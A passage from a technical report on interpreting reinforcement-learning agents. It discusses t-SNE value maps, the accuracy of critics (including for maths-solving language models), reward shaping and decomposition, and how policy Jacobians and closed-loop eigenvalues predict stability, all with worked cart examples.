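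In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) developed a method for examining DQN agents using t-SNE maps of their activations. They recorded 512 activations in each of 120,000 states, compressed these to 50 numbers per state, and ran t-SNE on the result. They coloured the points by estimated value, or by features such as remaining oxygen, and studied the clusters by hand. Clicking on a point showed the game screen for that state.

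The coloured maps exposed several faults. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent should collect six divers before surfacing, but having a diver on board did not raise the estimated value, and the agent never collected more than two. In Pacman, a bonus box worth 100 points appeared in a cluster with low values. Training had capped every reward at 1, so the box was worth no more than an ordinary brick. States from the start of each game, when the network receives blank frames in place of a history, formed separate clusters with wrong values. In Breakout, one cluster came from a simulator bug that let the ball pass through a tunnel before it was fully open.

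These discoveries depended on someone choosing useful features and recognising what the states in a cluster had in common. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) automates part of this work by drawing a graph of the transitions between clusters on top of the t-SNE map.

Other tools make it easier to move between views. *Vizarel*, a prototype by Deshpande and Schneider (2020), links plots of states, actions and rewards, so that clicking on a time step brings up the matching image. It also maps the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which some agents learn. PolicyExplainer, described by Saulières, shows the policy and value function as a whole and lets users inspect single states or runs. Users can also ask questions such as "why not?" and get answers in terms of the state's features. The tool works only if people can understand those features.

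### What the flattening distorts

In 50 dimensions, 51 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat page only three can, so a two-dimensional map has to distort some distances. t-SNE prioritizes preserving short distances, so the gap between two clusters may mean very little. It also adjusts for local density, which makes tight and loose clusters look more similar in size, and it can split a continuous range of states into separate clusters. A different random initialization or setting can produce a different arrangement.

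Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning*, drew a t-SNE map of the states that four algorithms visited while controlling a simulated four-legged robot. They treated distance on the map as a measure of how different two states were, and inferred that their own algorithm explored more because its points were more spread out. It may have explored more, but the area that points cover on a t-SNE map is poor evidence of this. It would be fairer to count how many regions of the original state space each algorithm reached.

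### Phases of a running robot

Recent work on simulated robots maps whole runs to find repeating phases, such as landing and pushing off. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) took 5,000 steps from a trained HalfCheetah policy and reduced the 17 state variables to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. They then clustered the points, choosing the number of clusters that made the next cluster easiest to predict, which gave ten phases. After the sixth phase, the robot went straight back to the first about half the time. Almost as often, it leaned further back in the air and went through four more phases before starting again.

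In May 2026 the same group reported that this approach did not give consistent phases for other robots. Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, added the current action, the next state and the next action to the data for each step. They also changed how they chose the number of phases, using the score

C = Σ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) maxⱼ Pᵢⱼ, with j ≠ i.

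Here wᵢ is the share of steps in phase i, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the next step belongs to phase j. The score is high when the robot leaves each phase quickly and always for the same next phase. A second score, for rotation, measures how consistently the path circles the middle of the map in one direction.

| Average over ten seeds | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of phases, old method | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
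| Number of phases, new method | 10.3 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| Transition score, old method | 0.174 | 0.775 | 0.007 |
| Transition score, new method | 0.462 | 0.846 | 0.023 |
| Rotation score, old method | 0.371 | 0.614 | 0.403 |
| Rotation score, new method | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.476 |

Both scores rose for all three robots, but the comparison somewhat favors the new method. It chooses the number of phases partly by the transition score, and its data for each step already include the next step, which makes the next phase easier to predict. The transition score also depends on both how regular the order of phases is and how long they last. If every phase lasts n steps and always leads to the same successor, the score is 1/n². Walker2D's 0.023 could therefore come from a perfectly regular walk with phases of six or seven steps, or from a less regular one with shorter phases.

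Yasui and colleagues present the phases as structure that the policy has acquired internally, but their maps are built from states and actions, whereas the Atari work used the network's activations. Any repetitive motion would trace a loop on a map of states and actions, even the motion of a machine driven by a simple timer. The phases describe the combined behavior of the robot and its policy, and we would have to look inside the network to find out whether it represents them.

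## What a value function does not reveal about an agent's aims

Interpreting the highest region of a value map as the agent's goal works for the cart, because V(s) = −1.618s² is highest at the mark, where the cart ends up. This interpretation assumes that the critic is accurate, that the policy chooses its actions using the critic, and that a value identifies the future the agent is heading for.

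### Is the critic accurate?

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO and its predecessor TRPO. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the value network matched its training targets well, even for states held out of training, but its estimates were off by about 50% when compared with true returns.

Both results are possible because the network is trained to match V_old(s) + A rather than the true return. V_old is the network's own previous estimate, and A estimates how much better the recorded actions turned out than V_old predicted. A also depends partly on V_old, so a network can match its target closely while both are far from the true return.

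Such a critic can still be useful in training. PPO makes an action more or less likely according to the return minus the critic's estimate for that state. Subtracting any function b(s) of the state leaves the average update unchanged, because

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's weights. The subtraction only makes the updates less noisy. Ilyas and colleagues found that their critics reduced the noise much less than the true value function would have, yet agents trained without a critic earned almost ten times less reward.

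Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, looked for better critics by periodically adding random noise to copies of the current one and keeping whichever had the lowest prediction error on recorded data. This improved policies trained with PPO and two other actor-critic algorithms, so ordinary training had been producing worse critics than it could have.

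A critic's errors are also concentrated in places that matter for interpretation. Many algorithms train the actor to maximise the critic's estimate, and *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) notes that the policy then over-exploits regions where the critic wrongly predicts high values. The peaks of a value map are therefore the first places to check. *CACTO-BIC* (2026) adds that errors tend to be larger where the true value jumps, because a network built from continuous functions cannot reproduce a jump. Jumps typically occur at the boundary between two regions whose best routes lead to different places, and someone studying the agent's goals would most want the map to be reliable there.

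Some critics are accurate. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) compares critics with simulated returns on control problems whose true values are known, and finds that the two match well overall. An analyst with a simulator can check a critic similarly by running the policy many times from a sample of states and averaging the returns.

### Critics for language models

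Researchers have made this check in detail for language models trained to solve mathematical problems. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, V is the probability that the model will answer correctly, and researchers can measure it by having the model continue the same text many times.

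In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured the value of each step of a solution by sampling 256 continuations from it. Their critics did well on the standard measure, explained variance, with estimates that accounted for 0.7 to 0.9 of the variation in returns. But for the largest model, with seven billion parameters, the share of estimates within 0.05 of the measured value started low and only reached 65%. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic gave the best one the highest value about as often as chance for most of training. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps look more like the training data.

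A critic can have a high explained variance just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Suppose a model solves half its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 at every step of the easy problems and 0.05 at every step of the hard ones has an explained variance of 0.81, although its output is the same after a good step as after a bad one.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic's estimate at least moves in the same direction as the probability of success. They measured that probability at nine points in each solution, using 128 continuations per point. The PPO critic's estimate moved in the right direction 50.3% of the time at the first evaluated checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. One solution included the false conclusion that x = 0 was the only answer. The probability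 of success fell by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by almost four points.

Some of these disagreements must be measurement noise, since 128 continuations are too few to settle the direction of a very small change. But counting only the clearer changes made little difference. With the policy held fixed, a standard critic scored 50.5% on all changes and 51.2% on the clearer ones. Wang and colleagues' critic, which calculates each estimate by summing contributions from every position in the text, reached 53.9%. Training with it raised the average maths score of an eight-billion-parameter model by 8.4 percentage points over PPO, so a critic can greatly improve training and still be nearly useless for following a solution step by step.

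For these language models, reading a rise in the value trace as the agent recognising an opportunity would be wrong about half the time. That is also the natural reading of the Breakout trace in the previous section, which rose as the ball was about to break through the wall. Smaller control problems with frequent rewards may be easier for a critic, but a high explained variance is not enough to show that a critic's trace can be trusted.

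### Does the policy use the critic?

In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) point out that a DQN agent uses its value estimates to act, whereas PPO and TD3 agents use theirs to learn. A trained PPO agent therefore runs without its critic and does not use the values on the map to choose actions.

The critic may depend on information that the policy ignores. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of an agent that follows signs that show the direction and distance to a goal. The agent uses only the directions, but the distances help predict its return. An analyst who found that the critic responded strongly to distance could wrongly conclude that the agent used distance to choose its actions.

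A DQN agent chooses its actions only by comparing their Q-values within a state. Adding 100 to every action's Q-value in one state would create a bright spot on the value map without changing what the agent does there.

### One value, two futures

Even an exact value does not always reveal which route an agent will take. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that makes two moves, each either up or down. The first move earns nothing. The second earns 2 if it goes in the same direction as the first and 1 otherwise. The agent can get the best return, 2, by going up twice or down twice, so V = 2 at the start whichever of these routes it will take.

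Yau and colleagues present a theorem that if a problem has several optimal policies, no post-hoc method can recover the agent's expected future from its values. This is too strong as worded, because a machine with two buttons that do the same thing has several optimal policies but only one future. The proof also considers only the value at the start. With the full table of Q and a map of the moves, an analyst could work out that up-up and down-down are the two best routes, leaving only the tie at the start unresolved. The analyst can resolve that tie by running the trained policy and seeing which way it goes.

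A single value can be uninformative even when two options' values are not tied. Towers and colleagues describe a drone choosing between a path that ends in a treasure worth 4 points and a path with four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the treasure path has a value of 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26, and the coin path 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 3.52. These values are similar, although the coin path gives its reward gradually and the treasure path gives it all at once.

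An analyst with the policy and a simulator can see what the agent will do, but not necessarily what experience led to its estimates. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The agent stopped drawing cards too early because its estimates gave too much weight to going bust. Simulating more hands would show the cautious play and the true odds, but not the distorted odds behind the agent's estimates.

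### Changing the map without changing the policy

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent during training, which is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

never changes which policies are optimal, where Φ is any function of the state. They also showed that, in general, only bonuses of this form come with that guarantee. The reason they are harmless is that almost everything cancels. Over a whole run the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, plus a term for the end of the run that disappears with discounting if Φ is bounded. The agent cannot change its starting state, so the bonus favors no action over another. In every state, V and Q both fall by Φ(s).

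The cart problem has no discounting, so the potential at the end of the run affects the total bonus. Any policy with a finite penalty brings the cart to the mark, so its bonuses add up to Φ(0) − Φ(s₀), which is still the same for all such policies.

Now let Φ be the cart's own value function. Near the mark, where the limit on actions plays no part, the new values are

V(s) = 0 and Q(s,a) = −2.618(a + 0.618s)².

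The best action is still a = −0.618s, but the value map is flat. At s = 1, for example, the cart receives its usual reward of −1.382 and a bonus of 1.382, which sum to zero. The shaped reward only penalises departures from the optimal rule, so the map no longer shows that the mark is special.

Shaping can also put the value function's peak in the wrong place. If Φ(s) = V(s) + (s − 3)², where V is the original value function, the new value function is 9 − (s − 3)², which peaks at s = 3.

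| Position | Best action | Original value | Value with Φ = V | Value with Φ = V + (s − 3)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −59.62 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | −1 | −33.62 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | −1 | −16.62 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | −6.62 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | −0.618 | −1.62 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column peaks at 3, yet a cart at 3 immediately heads for the mark. It earns 1 for moving from 3 to 2, 3 for moving from 2 to 1, and 5 more over the rest of the way. The value is highest at 3 because the most reward is still to come from there, and it falls as the cart collects that reward. Better training would not fix the misleading map, because the agent in this example already has an exact critic and acts optimally.

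Watching the cart would not reveal which of the three rewards it was trained on. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies, and notes that observing behavior across several tasks can rule out some candidate rewards. Such observations cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by the kind of bonus Ng and colleagues described, because that bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment.

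### Recording more during training

Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the expected future while the agent learns. Alongside Q, they store a belief map H(s,a), which has an entry for every state and action. Each entry gives the expected number of times, discounted, that the agent will take that action in that state after first taking a in s. Whenever Q-learning updates Q(s,a), the method also makes the update

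H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[e(s,a) + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a)].

Here α is the learning rate, a* is the action with the highest Q in the next state, and e(s,a) is a table with a 1 in the entry for (s,a) and zeros elsewhere. This is the Q-learning update with e(s,a) in place of the reward.

A belief map is consistent with Q if multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives Q:

Q(s,a) = Σ H(s,a)[x,u] R(x,u), summed over all states x and actions u.

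If H and Q both start at zero, this is true at first, and every update preserves it because both tables move by the same fraction towards matching targets. In the two-move example, both first moves have a Q of 2, but the belief map for going up contains a second move up, and the map for going down contains a second move down. Yau and colleagues found a real case in a taxi game, where the best and second-best actions led to different but equally good routes. For the cart, the map would be the same under all three rewards in the table because it depends on where the cart goes.

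The guarantee does not extend to deep Q-learning, because neural networks start with random weights. Size is another obstacle, because a problem with 500 states and six actions has 3,000 state–action pairs, and a full set of belief maps for it has nine million entries. The method is also not post-hoc, because it must be switched on before training. However, H never affects Q, so anyone with a complete log of the updates could reconstruct H later.

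Reward decomposition splits the return by type of reward instead. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, learn a separate Q_c for each type c, with Q equal to their sum. Each Q_c moves towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺),

where a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q. It matters that every component uses the same next action. In an earlier method, called HRA, each component assumed the next action that was best for its own reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a grid with gold and treasure. Standing next to the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall, because one component counted on collecting the treasure next and another on collecting the gold. With a shared next action, they proved that the components in a table converge to the correct values for the optimal policy.

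The cart's return can be split into a penalty for distance and a penalty for movement. This separates the two rules from earlier in the report that had the same total value. Starting from s = 1, the components are:

| Rule | Distance | Movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −0.5s | −1.333 | −0.333 | −1.667 |
| a = −0.618s | −1.171 | −0.447 | −1.618 |
| a = −0.75s | −1.067 | −0.600 | −1.667 |

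Decomposition also helps explain individual actions. Jumping straight from 1 to the mark incurs a penalty of 1 for distance and 1 for movement. The optimal action's distance penalty is 0.171 higher, but its movement penalty is 0.553 lower. When there are many reward types, Juozapaitis and colleagues show only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

The standard reward for LunarLander combines bonuses for landing with shaping terms for the craft's angle, speed and distance from the pad. Decomposition can show how much of a value comes from each component, though the designer still has to choose the categories. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extends decomposition to actor-critic algorithms. In these algorithms, the components describe the feedback that trained the actor,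 but the actor doesn't use them to choose actions.

Towers and colleagues split the value by time. Their network predicts the reward at each of the next N steps and the total after that, so the drone's coin path becomes (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) and the treasure path (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26). This would not distinguish the routes in the two-move example, since both give (0, 2). The method also requires training a new network. Towers and colleagues start from existing Atari agents and reach similar scores, but the explanation describes the retrained agent, which may choose differently from the original. In the goal-identification study described earlier, reward forecasts helped people only slightly.

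### Explaining an agent that is already trained

The simplest post-hoc method is to force the agent to take the action in question, let its policy choose every later action, and record what happens. *TalkToAgent* (2025) does this with a simulator and also has a language model rewrite the reward function's code to report each component separately. Together, the simulation and the separate reward components provide much of what reward decomposition offers, without retraining the agent. A single simulated run can mislead if the environment is random, so an analyst should run many and report how often each outcome occurs.

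*TalkToAgent* contrasts its approach with methods that need retraining and includes among them the work of Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. That is a mistake, because Ruggeri and colleagues leave the policy alone and train separate predictors. For each action, these estimate the probability that a chosen event, such as running out of fuel, will happen exactly h steps later. The predictors first learn Q_h, the expected discounted count of the event from now up to step h. Subtracting neighbouring values then isolates a single step:

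O_h = (Q_h − Q_{h−1}) / γʰ.

They can learn from data collected by a different, more exploratory policy, so they also cover actions that the agent would never choose.

Ruggeri and colleagues tried this on a taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With ten units of fuel, the predictors showed that the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With nine units, it would probably refuel first and finish more than ten steps later. A plot of V at the two fuel levels could show a drop in value, but not that the plan had changed.

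The taxi problem is small enough to calculate the correct probabilities. The average squared errors were all below 0.001, and Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose, depending on the event, and reached 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. Explanations of why the agent rejected an alternative rely on predictions for actions it didn't choose, so it would be wise to check important answers in a simulator.

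*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only recordings of the agent's behavior, not its reward or its network. The analyst describes each state in a few readable terms, counts how often each action and transition occurs, and proposes desires the agent might have. The method then calculates how strongly the behavior in each state points towards fulfilling each desire. Where no proposed desire fits, the analyst can look for another. For the cart, "be at the mark" would fit from every starting position, while "be at 3" would fail as soon as the cart moved away from 3. The result would be the same whether the cart had been trained on the original reward or on either of the shaped ones.

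## The policy Jacobian and closed-loop stability

The policy Jacobian measures how a trained network's actions respond to small changes in the state. An analyst who has the network can compute it without knowing the reward or trusting the critic. Combined with a model of the environment, it helps predict whether the agent will recover from a small disturbance.

### One derivative for every input and action

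For a policy with n state variables and m actions, the policy Jacobian is the m × n matrix

J = ∂π/∂s, with entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ.

Entry (i, j) of J is the rate at which action i changes as state variable j changes and the other state variables stay fixed. If the state shifts by a small amount δs, the action shifts by about Jδs. The cart has one state variable and one action, so its J is a single number, equal to −0.618 within 1.618 of the mark and 0 further out.

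Software finds J by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the network in turn. The two-unit network for the clipped rule is small enough to do by hand:

a = R(1 − 0.618s) − R(−1 − 0.618s) − 1.

R has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. At s = 1, the first unit receives 0.382 and is on, while the second receives −1.618 and is off, so J = −0.618. At s = 3, both units are off and J = 0. At s = −3, both are on, but their contributions to J cancel, so J = 0. At s = 1.618, the curve has a corner and no derivative, so the software computes J using whatever slope its programmers chose for R at zero.

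In a larger network, one backward pass from an action gives its derivatives with respect to every input, so a robot with 28 actions needs 28 passes. An analyst who can run the policy but not see its weights can estimate a derivative by moving one input slightly up and down and dividing the change in the action by the change in the input.

Control engineers write a linear controller as a = −Ks, where K is the gain matrix, so its Jacobian is −K in every state. A neural network policy's Jacobian, J, is the local equivalent of −K, and how much it varies between states shows how far the policy is from linear. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Estimation for Partial Differential Equations*, Mowlavi and Benosman (2023) trained policies to estimate the motion of a simulated fluid from a few sensors, with each action correcting the current estimate. The size of J varied widely along the runs, so the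 policies were strongly nonlinear. A constant size would not have shown that they were linear, because the nonlinear rule a = −0.618|s| also has a slope of constant size.

Mowlavi and Benosman credit this nonlinearity for their policies' large advantage over a Kalman filter, the standard linear method, when sensors are few. The spread of J shows that the policies are nonlinear, but it does not show whether the nonlinearity causes the advantage.

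### Units and directions

Recording the cart's position in centimetres but its movement in metres changes J from −0.618 to −0.00618, although the cart behaves as before. If a policy takes a position, a speed and a temperature, the columns of J are in three different units and can't be meaningfully compared without a common scale. One remedy is to multiply each column by the amount its input typically varies.

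The same warning applies to the Frobenius norm, which condenses J into one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ, gives more detail. The first column of V is the combination of state changes to which the actions respond most strongly, and the first column of U is the resulting combination of action changes. The first diagonal entry of Σ is the size of the action change divided by the size of the state change.

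The direction of greatest response may be one in which the state never moves. Take the cart with two position sensors that always agree, close to the mark, and three policies that use them differently:

| Policy | J | Norm of J | Change in action if both readings rise by 0.01 | If only the second rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first sensor | (−0.618, 0) | 0.618 | −0.006 | 0 |
| Uses the average | (−0.309, −0.309) | 0.437 | −0.006 | −0.003 |
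| Mostly uses the difference | (9.382, −10) | 13.7 | −0.006 | −0.1 |

All three policies behave identically as long as the sensors agree. The third policy's J is very large, so an analyst could conclude that the policy depends heavily on both readings in opposite ways. Training on matching sensors would not prevent such weights. The analyst should multiply J by a change in the state that can actually occur, here (1, 1), which gives a response of −0.618 for every policy. The full J is still useful because it shows how a policy would respond if one sensor developed a fault.

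### Deriving the Jacobian from the critic

The section on value maps noted that the curvature of Q affects how sensitive a policy is. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, derive the exact relationship. Let a*(s) be the action with the highest Q in state s. If it lies strictly between the action limits, Q is flat there:

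∂Q/∂a = 0 at a = a*(s).

This equation holds in every nearby state as well, so the total derivative of its left side with respect to s is also zero:

∂²Q/∂a∂s + (∂²Q/∂a²)J = 0, and so J = −(∂²Q/∂a²)⁻¹ ∂²Q/∂a∂s.

The derivation assumes that Q has continuous second derivatives and that a* is a local maximum where Q curves downwards in every action direction. It gives the Jacobian of the critic's best action, which the actor only approximates.

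Near the mark, the cart's Q is −(s² + a² + 1.618(s + a)²). Its second derivative with respect to a is −5.236, and its mixed derivative is −3.236, so J = −3.236/5.236 = −0.618, the slope of the optimal rule. The shaping bonuses in the previous section do not change J, because they subtract from Q a function of s alone, whose derivative with respect to a is zero.

According to the formula, a policy is twitchy either because the slope of Q with respect to the action changes quickly from state to state, or because the peak of Q is so flat that small changes in slope move it a long way. If an error in the critic changes the slope of the cart's Q by 0.1, the best action moves by 0.1/5.236, or 0.019. With a hundredth of the curvature, the same error would move it by 1.9.

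Trained critics often fail the curvature condition. On five of Lee and colleagues' six simulated control tasks, ordinary TD3 critics satisfied it in only 14% to 47% of visited states. On the sixth, an arm reaching for a target, they satisfied it almost everywhere. Where the condition fails, the analyst cannot get the policy's J from the formula and should differentiate the actor itself.

### Saturated and discrete actions

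The derivation also fails once the action reaches its limit, because the slope of Q with respect to the action is no longer zero at the best permitted action. At s = 3 the cart's best action is −1. There the second derivative is −7.236 and the mixed derivative is −5.236, so the formula gives −0.724. The true J is 0, since the cart pushes left at full strength at s = 2.9, 3 and 3.1.

A policy can still depend on its input where J is zero. At s = −3, J is also zero, but the push is in the opposite direction. The state determines which limit applies, and you can see this only by changing the state enough to leave the flat region. The next section covers such larger changes and image inputs.

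Policies that choose from a list of actions have the same problem in every state, because their output stays constant until it jumps. For a DQN agent, an analyst can differentiate the gap between two Q-values instead. Suppose the cart may only push left at full strength or do nothing, and compares the two using the Q above. Then

Q(s,−1) − Q(s,0) = 3.236s − 2.618.

At s = 0.7 the gap is −0.353, so the cart does nothing. Dividing the gap by its slope shows that the cart would start pushing 0.109 further right, at s = 0.809. This estimate is exact because the gap is a straight line. With a neural network, the estimate would be a first guess to check by running the policy.

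### Averages over many states

Researchers average J over a sample of states to rank inputs by their influence on a whole policy. The choice of sample matters as much here as it did for fidelity. The cart's average J is −0.20 over states spread evenly between −5 and 5, because two-thirds of those states are saturated. Over a 100-step run starting at 5, it is −0.59.

Sensitivities with opposite signs can also cancel when averaged. Suppose half of the carts have the crossed wires described earlier, and the policy receives a second input w, equal to 1 for normal wiring and −1 for crossed. The rule a = −0.618ws controls both kinds of cart near the mark. The average of ∂a/∂s across the carts is zero, even though position affects every action. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.618 but doesn't show the direction of the effect.

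*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studies a PPO agent trained to run the compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air. The agent's inputs are the system pressure, demand forecasts and the current level of each compressor. The researchers differentiated the network at 800 randomly generated states and averaged the absolute values of the derivatives for each input.

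Pressure had the most influence on the agent's actions in all four versions of the system. With one compressor, the other inputs had almost no influence. With three compressors, the first forecast, five seconds ahead, had some influence, while later forecasts and compressor levels had little. In a simulation of one representative day, based on factory data, the agent used about 4% less energy than the installed controller by keeping the pressure lower.

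Scaling probably exaggerates pressure's lead. The normalised pressure runs from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecast can approach 1, so a derivative per unit describes a larger change in pressure than ever occurs. Shapley values, which depend on the range each input covers, also rank pressure first, but by a smaller margin. In one version, they ranked a compressor's level above the first forecast, while the derivatives ranked it below. The agent's output jumps as it brings in another compressor, which neither average would show. Bezold and colleagues found these jumps by holding the pressure fixed and sweeping the forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity.

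### Large Jacobians and jerky motion

When J is large, sensor noise or a slight wobble produces a big change in the action, which disturbs the state again. In a robot, this can cause rapid shaking that wears out motors. Researchers have tested this explanation by training policies to have smaller Jacobians.

Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, trained a simulated human figure with 28 joints to copy recorded movements. They added 10‖J‖² to the PPO loss, where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of the action Jacobian. This made each round of training about 1.5 times slower for an ordinary network, so they also designed a Linear Policy Net, which reads the target pose and outputs a gain matrix K and an offset. The action is K times the figure's state plus the offset and the target joint angles, so J equals K.

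People can control their movements at up to about 10 Hz, so the researchers measured how much of the action signal's energy lay above that frequency:

| Movement | No penalty | Penalty, ordinary network | Penalty, Linear Policy Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Table-tennis footwork | 27.1% | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| Backflip | 26.6% | 4.0% | 8.7% |

The comparison between the first two columns is the cleaner one, since the network stays the same and only the penalty changes. A small J does not rule out fast-changing actions, however. If the target pose is also an input, the action changes at the rate

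da/dt = J(ds/dt) + the change due to the moving target.

In a backflip both the state and the target change quickly. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is why the penalty helps less there.

The gain matrices also show how many separate responses a movement needs. Keeping only the 14 largest of the 28 singular values in the walking policy's matrices preserved its performance. With two, the figure still walked, but less well. The backflip needed 20 and the cartwheel 22. The matrices are readable because the researchers restricted the policy's form before training, so this is not post-hoc interpretation. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, but Xie and colleagues note that the pieces are usually too small to be manageable unless training encourages larger ones.

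Lee and colleagues' method, PAVE, changes the critic but not the actor. It penalises critics whose slope with respect to the action varies quickly between neighbouring or successive states, or whose peaks are too flat. With TD3 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, a measure of shaking fell from 2.72 to 0.95, and the return rose slightly. On a two-legged walker, the two slope penalties reduced shaking from 1.99 to 1.50 but also lowered the return. Adding the penalty on flat peaks reduced shaking to 1.27 and produced the highest return, which is consistent with the formula for J.

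With SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, methods that penalise the actor directly gave smoother actions than PAVE on four of the six tasks. This makes it hard to fully accept the paper's conclusion that the critic's shape is the fundamental cause of unstable actions.

### From the policy to the closed loop

To find out what happens after an action, the analyst also needs the environment's response. If the next state is s′ = f(s,a) and the agent follows a = π(s), the chain rule gives the closed-loop Jacobian

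A = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)J.

For the cart, s′ = s + a, so both derivatives of f are 1. Near the mark, A = 1 − 0.618 = 0.382, the closed-loop factor found in the worked problem.

With several state variables, A is a matrix, and the test uses its eigenvalues. These are the factors by which A stretches disturbances along certain directions, and complex eigenvalues also describe rotation. At an equilibrium, a state that the policy maintains, small disturbances die out if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1 and grow if any magnitude is above 1. In continuous-time models, they die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Unlike the norm of J, eigenvalues do not depend on the units of the state.

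If the same policy controls a cart whose motor moves it four times as far, J is still −0.618, but A = 1 − 4 × 0.618 = −1.47, so the cart overshoots the mark by more each time. Starting from 0.1, it eventually bounces forever between about 2.2 and −1.8, where the limit on the action stops the overshoot from growing. We can tell from the eigenvalue that the cart will leave the mark, but not where it will end up. Koopman analysis, covered later in the report, is an attempt to extend the use of eigenvalues beyond the neighbourhood of an equilibrium.

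Saturation also changes A. Where J = 0, the original cart has A = 1, so two carts at 4 and 4.1 both move toward the mark but stay 0.1 apart until they reach the central zone.

A policy that closely matches a stable one can fail this test. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) trained networks to copy optimal actions for an unstable flow described by 64 state variables. The training was supervised, but the resulting controllers map states to actions, as reinforcement-learning policies do. A network may not hold the system exactly at its target, so the researchers searched for each controller's equilibrium and computed the eigenvalues there. They also ran 100 simulations for each controller from difficult starting points. Standard networks were locally stable only when their actions were very accurate, and some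 of the most accurate still failed in simulation. In one run, the flow followed the optimal path until about time 15 and then became unstable.

Accuracy concerns the height of a curve, while stability depends on its slope. The rule

a = −0.618s + 0.01 sin(300s)

never differs from the cart's optimal rule by more than 0.01. At the mark, though, its slope is 2.382, so A = 3.382 and the cart cannot settle there. The practical harm is small, because the cart stays within about 0.012 of the mark. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove a general version of this: if the largest error in the actions is small enough, a system that starts near its target stays within a distance proportional to that error. In their fluid problem, some networks' errors were evidently too large for this protection. Every network they built around a linear controller, with a correction that vanishes at the target, stabilised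 the flow.

### Small differences over a long run

A walking robot has no equilibrium to test, because it never stops moving. Instead, the analyst can multiply the closed-loop Jacobians along its path. After t steps, a small initial difference δs₀ has become

δsₜ ≈ Aₜ₋₁ … A₁A₀ δs₀.

The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which such differences grow:

λ = lim (1/t) ln(|δsₜ|/|δs₀|), as δs₀ shrinks to zero and t grows.

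If λ is negative, neighbouring paths converge. For a system with one variable, λ is the average of ln|A|. For the cart starting at 5, ln|A| is 0 during the four saturated steps and −0.962 at every later step, so the average tends to −0.962.

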